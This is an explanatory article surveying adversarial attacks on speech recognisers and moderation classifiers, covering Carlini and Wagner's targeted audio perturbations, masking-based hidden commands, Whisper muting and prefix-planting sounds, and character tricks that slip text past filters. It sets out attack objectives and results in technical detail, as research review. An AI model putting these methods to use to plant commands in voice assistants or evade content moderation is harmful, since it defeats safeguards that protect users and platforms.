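# Adversarial attacks on speech recognition and text moderation

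## How speech recognisers and text filters decide, and what counts as an attack

A speech recogniser turns recorded speech into text. Phones, smart speakers and captioning services depend on one. A moderation classifier is a model that scores or labels written messages according to whether they break a content rule, and online platforms use such models to check far more posts than their staff could read. Both kinds of system work well on ordinary input but can fail on input that somebody has deliberately altered, even when the alteration would not mislead a human listener or reader. For example, adding a faint signal to a recording can produce a wrong transcript, and spelling an insult oddly can make a classifier label it harmless. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example and the alteration a perturbation.

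The term "adversarial example" comes from research on image recognition, but researchers had already demonstrated such attacks against simple spam filters by 2004, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute. Every such attack exploits some step between the input and the decision.

### From sound wave to transcript

When someone says "please lock the back door tonight" to a phone, the phone measures the sound wave thousands of times a second and stores the measurements as a row of numbers. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which uses 16,000 measurements per second, so a two-second sentence becomes 32,000 numbers.

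None of those numbers alone corresponds to a word, or even to a vowel, so the software cuts the row into overlapping frames, each 25 milliseconds long, with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds. This gives about 200 frames for the sentence. For each frame, the software computes how strong the sound is at different frequencies, sorts the result into 80 bands and takes the logarithm. The bands follow the mel scale, which spaces frequencies roughly as human hearing does, and the logarithm imitates the way people perceive loudness. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on voice systems by Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), reports that many systems also remove silence and high frequencies beforehand. In the systems it describes, engineers wrote these early steps as fixed formulas. The formulas only approximate the ear, and some attacks rely entirely on the differences between them and human hearing.

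The frequency features then go to a neural network. In one common design, the network gives every frame a probability for each letter of the alphabet. A slowly spoken "lock" may come out as "ll-o-cc-k", because one sound lasts for several frames, and a decoding step then searches for the most likely words for that string. Whisper uses an encoder-decoder design instead. The encoder condenses the frames into internal vectors, and the decoder produces the transcript one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, basing each choice on the sound and the text so far. In both designs the choices depend on one another, so an attacker who wants a particular sentence in the transcript has to steer all of them at once.

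The standard measure of a transcript's quality is the word error rate. The online course page *Module 1* gives the formula:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words actually spoken

If someone says "please lock the back door tonight" and the recogniser returns "please look the door tonight now", it has substituted "look" for "lock", deleted "back" and inserted "now". Three errors over six spoken words give a word error rate of 50%. The rate can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors.

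Word error rate doesn't account for how much an error changes the meaning. Transcribing "Please lock the back door tonight" as "Please unlock the back door tonight" gets one word in six wrong, about 17%, but reverses the instruction. The measure also penalises harmless differences in formatting. Radford and colleagues found that tidying up the text before scoring cut the measured error rate by up to half on some datasets. Error rates also vary widely without any attack. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give rough figures for the best systems of 2023–24 of 1.4% on clearly read audiobooks, 5.8% on telephone calls between strangers and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. An error rate of 25% after an attack is therefore a serious result for an audiobook but normal for a dinner party.

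### From written comment to decision

A written comment goes through fewer steps than speech. The computer stores the comment as a row of character codes. A program called a tokeniser splits the row into tokens, usually whole words for common words and fragments for rare ones, and looks each token up in a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, and uses all the vectors to compute the probability that the comment breaks the rule. If this score is above a threshold, the platform may, for example, hide the comment or send it to a human reviewer.

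A tokeniser converts text into vocabulary entries before the model processes it, so an odd letter that a reader would hardly notice can change what the model receives. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) points out that most language models have no built-in notion that two characters look alike. An unfamiliar character can break a well-known word into meaningless fragments. It can also turn the word into a generic "unknown" token, as *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) describes for systems that check factual claims. In both cases, the network may not receive the word that should have determined its decision.

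Some platforms use an LLM moderator instead. The operator gives a large language model the content rule in plain words and asks whether a message breaks it. The message still passes through a tokeniser, but the model may return only a verdict, with no score for the operator to set a threshold on.

Where there is a threshold, the obvious reply to evasion is to lower it, so that doctored messages no longer slip underneath. The trouble is that harmful posts are rare. Take an invented platform with 10 million posts, of which 0.1%, or 10,000, are harmful. Its filter has 90% recall, meaning that it catches 90% of the harmful posts, and a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Both figures sound respectable. The filter catches 9,000 harmful posts and wrongly flags 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags are right. Now suppose that a lower threshold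 raises recall to 95% and the false-positive rate to 3%:

| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts caught | 9,000 | 9,500 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 99,900 | 299,700 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8% | 3% |

The platform has bought 500 extra catches with almost 200,000 extra false alarms, about 400 for each.

Test results can hide this problem, because test sets usually contain far more harmful messages than real traffic does. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained a small language model to recognise SMS spam and tried it on 558 messages. It caught 66 of the 71 spam messages and wrongly flagged 2 of the 487 legitimate ones, so 97% of its flags were right. But one message in eight in that test was spam. At the same error rates, in a stream where one message in a thousand is spam, only about 18% of its flags would be right. (Two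 false alarms are too few to fix the rate precisely, but any plausible value leads to the same problem.)

### The vocabulary of attacks

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on a model f that gives an input x its correct label y. The attacker adds a perturbation η to make a new input, x′ = x + η, which a perfect model would still label y. The attack succeeds if f(x′) ≠ y. The attacker changes only the input; tampering with the model's training data is a different kind of attack, which NIST calls poisoning.

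An untargeted attack aims for any wrong output, while a targeted attack aims for a specific output chosen by the attacker. Abdullah and colleagues illustrate the difference with a recording of the word LOCK. An untargeted attack succeeds if the transcript is anything else, whereas a targeted attack might require it to be OPEN. Targets differ in difficulty, and CLOCK would probably be easier to reach than OPEN. For a moderation classifier with two labels, the distinction disappears because the only wrong answer for a harmful post is "harmless". The distinction matters a great deal for a speech recogniser, because garbling a transcript is much easier than producing a chosen one, as the 2018 attack on the DeepSpeech network did.

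Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Few attackers of commercial systems have this knowledge, and NIST justifies assuming it mainly as a way of testing against the worst case. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. If a filter returns a score, the attacker can change one word, check whether the score fell, and continue from there. A filter that returns only a verdict gives the attacker much less information. Abdullah and colleagues add an attacker who knows even less, a caller who knows only that some unseen system will transcribe her calls.

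Some perturbations are computed for one exact recording, so the attacker must have that recording first and repeat the computation for each new one. A single universal perturbation works on many inputs, so an attacker could prepare it before anyone has spoken. *Speech Robust Bench* (2024), a suite of tests for speech recognisers, includes both kinds.

An attack transfers when it succeeds against a model other than the one it was built on. An attacker facing a black-box target can train a substitute model, attack that with full knowledge of it, and try the result on the target. This often works with images, but the early evidence for sound was discouraging. In 2020, Abdullah and colleagues trained the same speech recogniser more than once, with the same data, settings and random starting point, and found that gradient-based attacks on one copy hardly ever fooled another. *A Modularized Approach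 to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021), however, argues that gradient-based attacks on sound can transfer, so the 2020 result is best read as a finding about the attacks of its time. Transfer can also mean that an attack survives a change of medium, such as when a doctored sound file is played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence or revised in response to the defence's decisions. For example, a language model might rewrite a post until a moderator lets it through. A defence should be judged by how well it withstands adaptive attacks. NIST describes a history of defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. It cites an exercise in which researchers designed adaptive attacks against 13 published defences and got past all of them.

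Studies usually give the attack success rate, the share of attempts that fool the model, as their main result, but they count attempts differently. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, measure the share of inputs for which an attack finds at least one working perturbation. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, measure the share of altered messages that the model misjudges. Two studies that both report 80% can therefore mean different things, and the quality of their altered inputs can also differ.

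### Changes nobody hears and changes everybody can read

What makes an altered input "good" depends on the medium. Sound is continuous: an attacker can raise or lower any of the 32,000 numbers in a two-second recording by a tiny amount, and the result is still a recording. That makes calculus available. The gradient of a model's error tells a white-box attacker, for every number at once, which way to nudge it to bring the output closer to the target. It is the same calculation that trains the network, except that here the network stays fixed and the input moves. Abdullah and colleagues write the attacker's problem, in essence, as finding the perturbation δ that minimises

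error(f(x + δ), target) + c × size(δ)

The first term shrinks as the output approaches the attacker's target. The second keeps the perturbation small, and the constant c sets the balance between the two. The attacker takes a small step, runs the model again and repeats.

The attacker cares whether people notice the perturbation, and its size is only a proxy for that. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways to make a perturbation hard to hear. Some attacks cap its amplitude. Others limit its strength relative to the original sound, or place it close to frequencies already in the recording, where people have trouble hearing it. A black-box attacker usually needs a stronger perturbation, which is easier to hear.

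Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, because there is no word halfway between "film" and "movie". Zhang and colleagues explain that a gradient method borrowed from images therefore tends to produce invalid characters, or a vector that matches no word. Attackers can still use gradients as hints, but they have to choose from a finite list of edits and test what each one does. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), volunteers who swapped words in film reviews by hand got a classifier to misjudge the review about half the time.

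The same study notes that readers can see any change to the words of a text. Changes to the underlying character codes can be an exception. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) showed in *Bad Characters* that some of them leave the displayed text looking the same, and *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) confirmed that such changes survive delivery as text messages and leave the text looking identical on Android phones and iPhones. All other edits are visible, so the test is whether readers still recover the meaning. Attackers need the meaning to survive too because, as Chai and colleagues observe, a threat reworded as a pleasantry gets past the filter but is no longer a threat.

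Results depend heavily on how strictly researchers enforce that test. Morris and colleagues took two well-known attacks that replace words with synonyms and asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the altered texts kept their meaning. The averages were 3.28 and 2.70, below the 4 the researchers required. Some of the "synonyms" had turned praise into mockery, so the classifier was not really wrong to change its label. When the researchers rebuilt one of the attacks with stricter checks on meaning and grammar, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. High success rates are therefore suspect when people haven't checked the altered texts.

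Requiring an attack to preserve a text's meaning is still less strict than requiring it to go unnoticed. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who download a pirated document and know that someone has altered it, but do not mind as long as they can read it. Much of what moderation classifiers look for is similar, because a misspelled insult remains an insult when its target notices the misspelling.

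## A recording that people and DeepSpeech hear differently

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, added a faint signal to existing recordings of people speaking and got DeepSpeech, a neural speech recogniser, to transcribe any phrase they chose. The closest earlier attack, Houdini, could only make a recogniser transcribe an ordinary recording as a phrase that sounded much like the original. Others had given recognisers hidden commands, but only by synthesising new audio.

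### From frames to a phrase

Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a recogniser that splits audio into 50 frames per second and gives each letter a probability in every frame. Its symbols also include the space and a "blank", written ε, which stands for no character. Picking one symbol per frame gives a long string, which the software reduces to a phrase by merging identical neighbours and then deleting the blanks. In Carlini and Wagner's example, "a a b ε ε b" first becomes "a b ε b" and then "a b b". Without the blanks, the two b's would merge, and the system could never spell "rubber".

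Many strings reduce to the same phrase, because people say the same words at different speeds and pause in different places. Each such string is one alignment of the phrase with the recording. Engineers who train the network know what the speaker said, but they don't know which frames each letter belongs to. The connectionist temporal classification loss, or CTC loss, gets round this by counting every possible alignment:

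probability of an alignment = the product of its symbols' probabilities, one per frame

probability of a phrase = the sum over all alignments that reduce to it

CTC loss = −log(probability of the phrase)

Take an invented recording only two frames long, and suppose that in both frames the network gives "a" a probability of 40% and the blank 60%. There are four possible strings:

| String | Probability | Phrase |
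|---|---|---|
| a a | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | a |
| a ε | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | a |
| ε a | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | a |
| ε ε | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | (nothing) |

The phrase "a" has a total probability of 64%, so its CTC loss is about 0.45. But the most likely alignment is "ε ε", which reduces to nothing. A real recording has too many alignments for the software to score every phrase, so it uses an approximate method, and the choice of method can change the transcript. Greedy decoding picks the most likely symbol in each frame and would return an empty transcript here. Beam search follows several alignments at once and compares the phrases they produce, so it would return "a".

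### Searching for the faint signal

Stated directly, the attacker's problem is to find the quietest perturbation δ that makes the transcript of x + δ equal the target phrase t. Gradient descent copes badly with that condition, because a transcript either matches or doesn't, and a near miss gives the search no hint of which way to go. Carlini and Wagner therefore fell back on the usual sum of size and error, and minimised

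|δ|² + c × ℓ(x + δ, t), while keeping the loudness of δ below a ceiling τ

Here |δ|² is the sum of the squared changes to the recording, and ℓ is the CTC loss for the target phrase, now weighted by c. Whenever the researchers found a perturbation that worked, they lowered the ceiling and searched again, until they could find no further solution. They computed the gradient back through the network and the frequency analysis in front of it to the individual sound measurements, which earlier researchers had found hard to do.

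On images, one step along the gradient can be enough to fool a classifier. When Carlini and Wagner tried a single step on DeepSpeech, they could make it transcribe the audio wrongly but could not make it produce a chosen phrase. The loss fell at first and then levelled off well short of the target. They attribute this to the frequency analysis and the many layers of computation that follow it, which make the output a highly nonlinear function of the input.

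For the main test, they took the first 100 test clips from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recorded speech, and chose 10 wrong phrases at random for each. They counted an attack as successful only if DeepSpeech's transcript matched the chosen phrase character for character. The attack succeeded on every clip-phrase pair, with an average distortion of −31 decibels (dB).

Their decibel figure compares the highest peak of the perturbation with the highest peak of the original recording:

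distortion in dB = 20 × log₁₀(peak of δ / peak of x)

A negative number means the perturbation is quieter than the speech, and each 20 dB decrease divides its amplitude by ten. At the average of −31 dB, the perturbation's peak amplitude is about 2.8% of the recording's. Carlini and Wagner compare this difference to the one between background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. The paper's claim that the two recordings are "over 99.9% similar" probably refers to energy, which is proportional to the square of amplitude, and 0.028 squared is about 0.0008. The 95% interval is wide, from −45 dB to −15 dB, or about 0.6% to 18% of the recording's peak, and a perturbation at the loud end of that range is not faint.

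Some of this distortion was unnecessary and came from the CTC loss. Suppose the target is "ABCD" and the network already returns "ABCX". Only the last letter has to change, but the CTC loss also falls when the network becomes more certain of the "A", so the search keeps adding noise to improve letters that are already right. Carlini and Wagner designed a replacement that is computed separately for each frame and measures how far the target character's score falls below the highest score of any other character. Once the target character scores highest, the loss for that frame is zero, and more noise there can't lower it. They also gave each character its own weight, because some characters are harder to force than others and a single weight would have to be large enough for the hardest one.

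A loss of this kind requires specifying which character belongs in which frame. The researchers ran the original attack first, then held the alignment it produced fixed while they shrank the perturbation. The average distortion fell to −38 dB, or about 1.3% of the peak. But because they had optimized for only one alignment, they could guarantee the result only against greedy decoding. Beam search also considers other alignments, and it often returned a sentence that was closer to the target than to the original but didn't match the target exactly. The two averages are therefore not directly comparable, since the lower one comes from attacking an easier decoder.

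Carlini and Wagner also got DeepSpeech to transcribe 50 characters per second, the most it can produce at one character per frame, with perturbations averaging −18 dB (about 13% of the peak). Starting from five-second clips of classical music with no speech in them, they got it to transcribe sentences at −20 dB (10%), though this took more computation. Silence was the easiest target. A perturbation more than 45 dB below the speech, under 0.6% of its peak, could make DeepSpeech return nothing for any phrase. This partly explains why they found longer recordings easier to attack. A long recording contains more sounds than the target needs, and the attacker can suppress the extra ones. With a short recording, the attacker has to create characters that nobody spoke.

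### What the attacker had to have

The 100% success rate depended on the attacker knowing all of DeepSpeech's parameters and feeding the altered file straight into it. Slight random noise, too weak to change the transcript of an ordinary recording, removed the planted phrase. Perturbations built to withstand such noise were about 10 dB louder, or roughly three times the amplitude, and those built to survive MP3 compression were about 15 dB louder. The attack also failed when a loudspeaker played the recording to a microphone. Later researchers worked on attacks that survive playback in a room, but these usually added audible noise. In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026), a newer recogniser returned the target phrase in 4 of 10 playbacks, but the perturbation was still audible as noise.

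In 2018, it was not known whether the same perturbation would fool a different recogniser. Later results were mostly discouraging, which may be partly due to DeepSpeech itself. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* suggests that perturbations computed on DeepSpeech fit that model too closely.

Each perturbation also worked on only one recording. Computing it took about an hour on a single graphics card, or a few minutes each when the researchers ran ten together. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019) later described fixed signals that cause errors in many recordings. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, call attacks that fit a signal to one utterance "retroactive", because the speaker has finished before the computation can start. Their own attack takes the opening seconds of an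 utterance and uses a language model to predict what the speaker will say next. A second network, trained in advance, then produces three seconds of fitted noise in 0.6 seconds on average. At best, this raised the word error rate of wav2vec 2.0, a more recent recogniser than DeepSpeech, from 2% to about 36%. However, the attack only garbles the transcript, and the noise was far from faint, at about a tenth of the speech's amplitude. Nobody in this line of work has shown an attack that makes a recogniser transcribe live speech as a sentence the attacker chose, as Carlini and Wagner did with recordings.

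### Hiding the noise under the speech

Carlini and Wagner assumed that people would not notice a perturbation if it was quiet enough. They conceded that their decibel figure might not be a perfect measure, and invited readers to listen for themselves. The Gradient described the finished audio as sounding identical to the original in an explainer from the same year, *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks*. Later listening tests showed that people could hear a difference.

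The weakness is the limit on the noise's peak loudness, which Carlini and Wagner borrowed from research on images. The limit is the same throughout the recording, so the search spreads a little noise evenly over the whole clip, including the pauses, where no speech covers it. The same amount of noise might go unheard during a loud vowel.

A loud tone makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect psychologists call auditory masking. For any recording, a program can estimate a masking threshold, which is how loud an added sound must be at each moment and frequency for people to hear it. MP3 files are small partly because the encoder discards detail below this threshold. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) used the thresholds from MP3 encoding to add sound where an encoder would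 have removed it.

They attacked Kaldi, a popular research toolkit in which a neural network scores the speech sounds and an older kind of statistical model assembles them into words. They also partly reverse-engineered the software of an Amazon Echo and concluded that it used Kaldi too. Like Carlini and Wagner, they knew the model completely and fed audio files directly into it. At every step of the search, they scaled the change at each moment and frequency by how far the perturbation there was still below the threshold, so it grew mainly where the original sound would cover it.

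The masking limits made the attack harder. On 70 recorded sentences, the word error rate between Kaldi's transcripts and the attackers' chosen text rose from 1.4% without the limits to 64% with them. The researchers cut the rate to 36%, and made the noise less audible, by first finding the timing of the target words that best fit the recording. In another trial, they gave the search more time and tested 100 random pairs of clips and targets for each setting. Between 91 and 98 pairs per setting ended in an exact match, depending on how strictly the researchers enforced the thresholds and whether the clip was speech or music. A ten-second clip took less than two minutes on a desktop processor.

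The researchers then had 22 people, wearing headphones in a soundproofed room, type out what they heard. Their word error rate was almost the same on the original recordings (12.59%) as on the altered ones (12.61%). None were native speakers of English, and the sentences came from the *Wall Street Journal*. Nobody recovered any of the hidden text beyond short words such as "is" and "the" that the original also contained. When the researchers played the perturbation by itself, no listener recognised it as speech.

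A second test examined whether people could tell that something had been added. Thirty people rated the sound quality of altered clips against the original, and the researchers discarded the ratings of three who had failed the built-in checks. Clips made with masking scored clearly higher than clips made without it, but most listeners still rated the original above both. The gap was smallest for a recording of birdsong, where the masked versions often scored nearly as well as the original.

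Schönherr and colleagues found it much easier to hide a command in music than in speech, although Carlini and Wagner had needed a louder perturbation for music (−20 dB, against −31 dB for speech). The two teams attacked different recognisers, so their results are not strictly comparable, but they would be consistent if music covers more noise than speech does. Peak loudness would then be a poor guide to what people notice. *WaveGuard* (2021), a study of defences, also hints at this. It reports that a second masking attack, from 2019, let the perturbation peak at up to 400 units on a scale that ends at 32,768, whereas Carlini and Wagner's peaked at 100.

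Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) presented that second attack in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*. They attacked Lingvo, a recogniser with the encoder-decoder design that Whisper also uses, and split the search into two stages. The first resembles the 2018 attack and finds a fairly small perturbation that works. The second drops the limit on peaks and penalises only the part of the perturbation that rises above the masking threshold. Starting directly with the second stage went badly, because it was hard to push a large perturbation under the threshold while also steering the transcript.

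Every attack on 1,000 audiobook clips made Lingvo output the target sentence exactly. Each clip had a different target, about as long as the original sentence. Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the same clips perfectly when they were unaltered. It reproduced the target sentences more reliably because the search adjusts each recording until the transcript matches the target.

The researchers also recruited 80 people online, removed three who failed simple control questions, and compared the masked perturbations with ones made by Carlini and Wagner's method for the same target phrases. Each person did one of three tasks, with headphones on and as many replays as they liked:

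| Share of answers | Unaltered recording | Carlini and Wagner's method | Masked perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard background noise in a single clip | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Picked the original as the more natural of two clips | 50% (pure guessing) | 82% | 66% |
| Judged the clip identical to the original | 85% | 24% | 76% |

The single-clip task is the closest to a real attack, since a victim would not have the original for comparison. The difference between 19% and 23% on that task was too small to distinguish from chance. When people compared the clips directly, they still picked out the original more often than they would have by guessing, so "imperceptible" in the paper's title is a slight overstatement. The older perturbations did far worse on all three tasks, which shows that they do not sound identical to the original.

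Neither of the masked attacks had to work when played aloud in a room. When Qin and colleagues passed their masked recordings through simulated rooms, the success rate dropped to 0%. Versions they strengthened against echo worked about half the time but sounded noisy to most listeners. Because masked attacks rely on sounds people can't hear, they are also vulnerable to a recogniser that ignores those sounds. *Dompteur* (2021), a defence designed around human hearing, forced perturbations back into the audible range.

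### Which sounds the perturbations confuse

Even if the perturbation doesn't sound like the target phrase to a person, it might push each speech sound towards a similar one as the recogniser processes it. The attack would then exploit a set of predictable confusions. Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) looked for these confusions in DeepSpeech in *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*. They used an attack like the 2018 one on recordings of 109 English speakers, with 16 target phrases ranging from "yes" to long sentences with many consonants.

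They report that with the perturbations, vowels tend to drift towards the neutral sound at the end of "sofa", a shift phoneticians call centralisation, and some consonants tend to give way to others. However, the paper has no table showing how often one sound replaced another. They measured instead whether software that identifies people by voice still matches the altered recording to its speaker. With the software set to accept one impostor in a thousand, it always made the match when the target phrase was "yes". When the target was a 19-word sentence about a wizard and a frog, one voice-identification model made the match 44% of the time and another 72%.

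The paper concludes that hissing sounds such as "s" and "sh" are especially unstable under attack, but length appears to matter more in its published figures. A six-word target full of such sounds kept match rates of 99% and 100%, although the scores separated speakers a little less cleanly than they did for "yes". The long phrases also needed more characters forced into the same recording, and for one of the densest, the figures cover only 47 of the 109 speakers. Because length, noise and phonetic content all changed together, 16 phrases are too few to show much about which one causes the instability.

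An attack's errors need to be compared with ordinary ones, because recognisers mix up similar sounds even when nobody is attacking them. *Phonetic Error Analysis of Raw Waveform Acoustic Models* (2026) counted such mistakes in several models and found the same pattern in each. For instance, the models confused bursts such as "t" with hisses such as "s", and vowels with other vowel-like sounds. Extra training reduced the number of errors but hardly changed which sounds the models confused. If altered recordings show the same confusions, the perturbation may only be making ordinary mistakes more frequent. To show that an attack exploits particular confusions, a study would have to find that substitution counts differ between attacked recordings and recordings with equally loud random noise.

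*Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019), which describes an attack that degrades chosen parts of a word, notes that listeners fill in a single damaged speech sound from its surroundings. This advantage may explain part of the gap between people's transcripts and DeepSpeech's.

Phonetic similarity can't be the whole explanation. Houdini relied on it, so it could only produce phrases that sounded like the original. Carlini and Wagner chose target phrases at random and succeeded with all of them. They also made DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as sentences, even though the music has no speech sounds to confuse. At most, similarity makes some targets easier to reach.

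## Whisper and short sounds that silence a transcript

OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, differs from DeepSpeech in its training and design. Radford and colleagues trained it on about 680,000 hours of recordings from the web and the transcripts that came with them. Some transcripts contain mistakes, but the recordings cover many languages, accents and kinds of background noise. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) attributes Whisper's tolerance of noise and unfamiliar accents to the amount and variety of this data.

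Whisper's design gave attackers a new target, because some tokens in its decoder's vocabulary are control signals rather than words. In the multilingual versions, the decoder starts from a token that marks the beginning of a transcript, followed by one for the language and one for the task, which is either transcribing the speech or translating it into English. If the user doesn't specify a language, the model detects it. The decoder then adds words until it produces a token that marks the end of the text, and the software stops. DeepSpeech had no such token, because it assigned a letter or a blank to every frame of the recording.

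### Ordinary noise and adversarial noise

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tested whether Whisper's tolerance of noise also protects it from attackers. They compared it with a recogniser from the SpeechBrain toolkit, which has a similar architecture but learned only from LibriSpeech, a collection of nearly 1,000 hours of audiobooks. Both had to transcribe 75 audiobook clips, first with random white noise as strong as the speech, and then with much weaker perturbations computed from each model's own gradients. The table gives the word error rates:

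| | Unaltered | White noise, as strong as the speech | Perturbation at 1.8% of the speech's amplitude | Perturbation at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain model | 2.4% | 89.1% | 75.9% | 63.2% |
| Whisper small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 75.4% | 61.5% |
| Whisper large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 45.3% | 34.1% |

Whisper small was far more robust than the SpeechBrain model to white noise, but no more robust to the attack. Whisper large was more robust to both, but the weakest perturbation still did slightly more damage than white noise with 10,000 times the energy. Random noise tests a model's average performance, whereas an attacker looks for the most damaging noise of a given strength. Training on varied recordings had mostly improved average performance.

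Olivier and Raj also made Whisper produce a sentence of their choice, with success rates between 53% and 100% depending on the version. They used only 17 clips, so each clip moves the rate by about six points and the ranking of the versions means little, though the multilingual versions did seem harder to attack. Their rule was to count a success only if the speech was at least 30 decibels stronger than the perturbation, but the reported average for Whisper large is 26.6 decibels, so some counted attacks must have broken it. The first token of the sentence was the hardest to force, and they had to give it extra weight in the search.

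Attacking the language detector was easier. Perturbations at about 0.6% of the speech's amplitude made Whisper medium misidentify the language, and its transcripts of Armenian and Lithuanian became mostly nonsense, with word error rates above 100%. Transcripts degraded less in languages with more training data. Olivier and Raj then computed a universal perturbation from 70 sentences, and it raised error rates by 20 to 40 percentage points.

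Because Whisper tolerates random noise, one possible defence is to add some to every recording before transcribing it. On the base model, this cut the error rate under attack from 90% to 36%, but raised the error rate on recordings that had not been attacked from 3.4% to 9.6%.

### A sound that ends the transcript

Early universal perturbations had to cover the whole recording. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) needed only 0.64 seconds of sound, placed before the speech. They searched for a segment that makes the end-of-text token the most likely first token. If Whisper outputs that token first, decoding stops and the transcript is empty, however long the speech is.

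To make one segment work on all speech, the researchers looked for the s that maximises

the product, over all training recordings x, of P(first token = end of text | s followed by x)

The search for the segment used gradients, as Carlini and Wagner had, with 2,864 audiobook recordings as training data. The segment had only 10,240 numbers, too few to overfit to the recordings. The search took between half an hour and eight and a half hours on one high-end graphics processor, depending on the size of the model.

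They then tried each segment on 2,939 other recordings. An attack counted as a success only if the transcript contained no words at all:

| Whisper version | Parameters | English-only model | Multilingual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 39 million | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| base | 74 million | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| small | 244 million | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| medium | 769 million | 99.5% | 97.8% |

They did not test Whisper large. Putting a random segment of the same length before the speech had no effect, so the result depends on the particular sound used. They also checked that Whisper's built-in speech detector had not classified the recordings as silence.

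The few recordings that the attack failed to mute were mostly long. With the multilingual medium model, their transcripts averaged 43 words without the attack, compared with 17 for the other recordings, and the attack still shortened them to an average of 25. Raina and colleagues also measured how strongly the first token depended on each part of the audio. When the attack on the multilingual tiny model worked, the token was about 170 times as sensitive to the attack segment as to the speech, but when it failed, the token was more sensitive to the speech.

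The segments worked almost as well on other English speech, muting every model on at least 92% of recordings from TED talks, BBC broadcasts and short clips by volunteers. When the task was switched to translating French, German, Russian and Korean, the segment for the tiny model still muted at least 94% of recordings, but the one for the medium model muted only 10% to 51%.

The paper calls the segment imperceptible, but it reports no listening test. The researchers kept the segment quieter than typical speech and expected it to sound like static. Half a second of static before someone speaks is probably audible. The attack succeeded less often when they made the segment shorter or quieter, especially against the larger and multilingual models.

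Raina and colleagues point out that the segment could hide hateful speech from a moderation system or keep an eavesdropper from transcribing a private recording. Someone who uploads a hateful video may not mind a short hiss at the start. But an empty transcript could reveal the attack, since speech-detection software could flag any recording that contains speech but yields no words. The researchers suggest transcribing with several different models as a defence, though they think the cost would deter most operators.

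### Planting words in live speech

An attacker who leaves a plausible transcript behind is harder to catch. In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) used a short sound before the speech to plant a phrase at the start of an otherwise ordinary transcript, replace the whole transcript with a chosen sentence, or garble it. The attacker computes the sound in advance with full knowledge of the recogniser, then plays it from a loudspeaker near someone who is about to speak. The attacker doesn't need to know what the person will say or exactly when they will start.

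The paper calls that last property "synchronization-free". Liu and colleagues name one earlier attack with a similar property, *AdvPulse* (2020), whose short sounds could be played at any moment during speech. But AdvPulse targeted systems that identify speakers or recognise ten fixed commands, neither of which produces free text. The new attack still needs some timing, because the sound has to come before the speech or in a pause.

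Replacing a whole transcript relies on the same weakness as muting. The sound makes the decoder write the attacker's sentence and then the end-of-text token, so the real speech never gets transcribed. This suits recognisers with a decoder that writes token by token. Models like DeepSpeech and wav2vec 2.0 label each frame separately, so a sound at the start can add words there but has little effect on later text. Liu and colleagues therefore tested planting a phrase on 13 open models of both kinds, but tested muting and whole-transcript replacement only on the eight that write token by token.

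In tests on audio files, the planted phrase appeared at the start of 97.6% of transcripts on average. After the phrase, 10% to 21% of Whisper's words differed from what it would otherwise have produced, compared with 1% to 4% for the other models. Replacing the transcript worked in 93.4% of cases on average, with the lowest rate, 83.9%, on Whisper large-v3.

The obvious way to garble a transcript is to push the output away from the correct words. This worked on small models but barely affected turbo, a fast version of Whisper large, where the error rate reached only 8%. Liu and colleagues then searched for a sound that pushed the encoder's internal vectors as far as possible from those for clean speech, which raised turbo's error rate to 101%. The decoder uses these vectors for every token, which would explain why disturbing them does more damage than pushing the output away from particular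 words.

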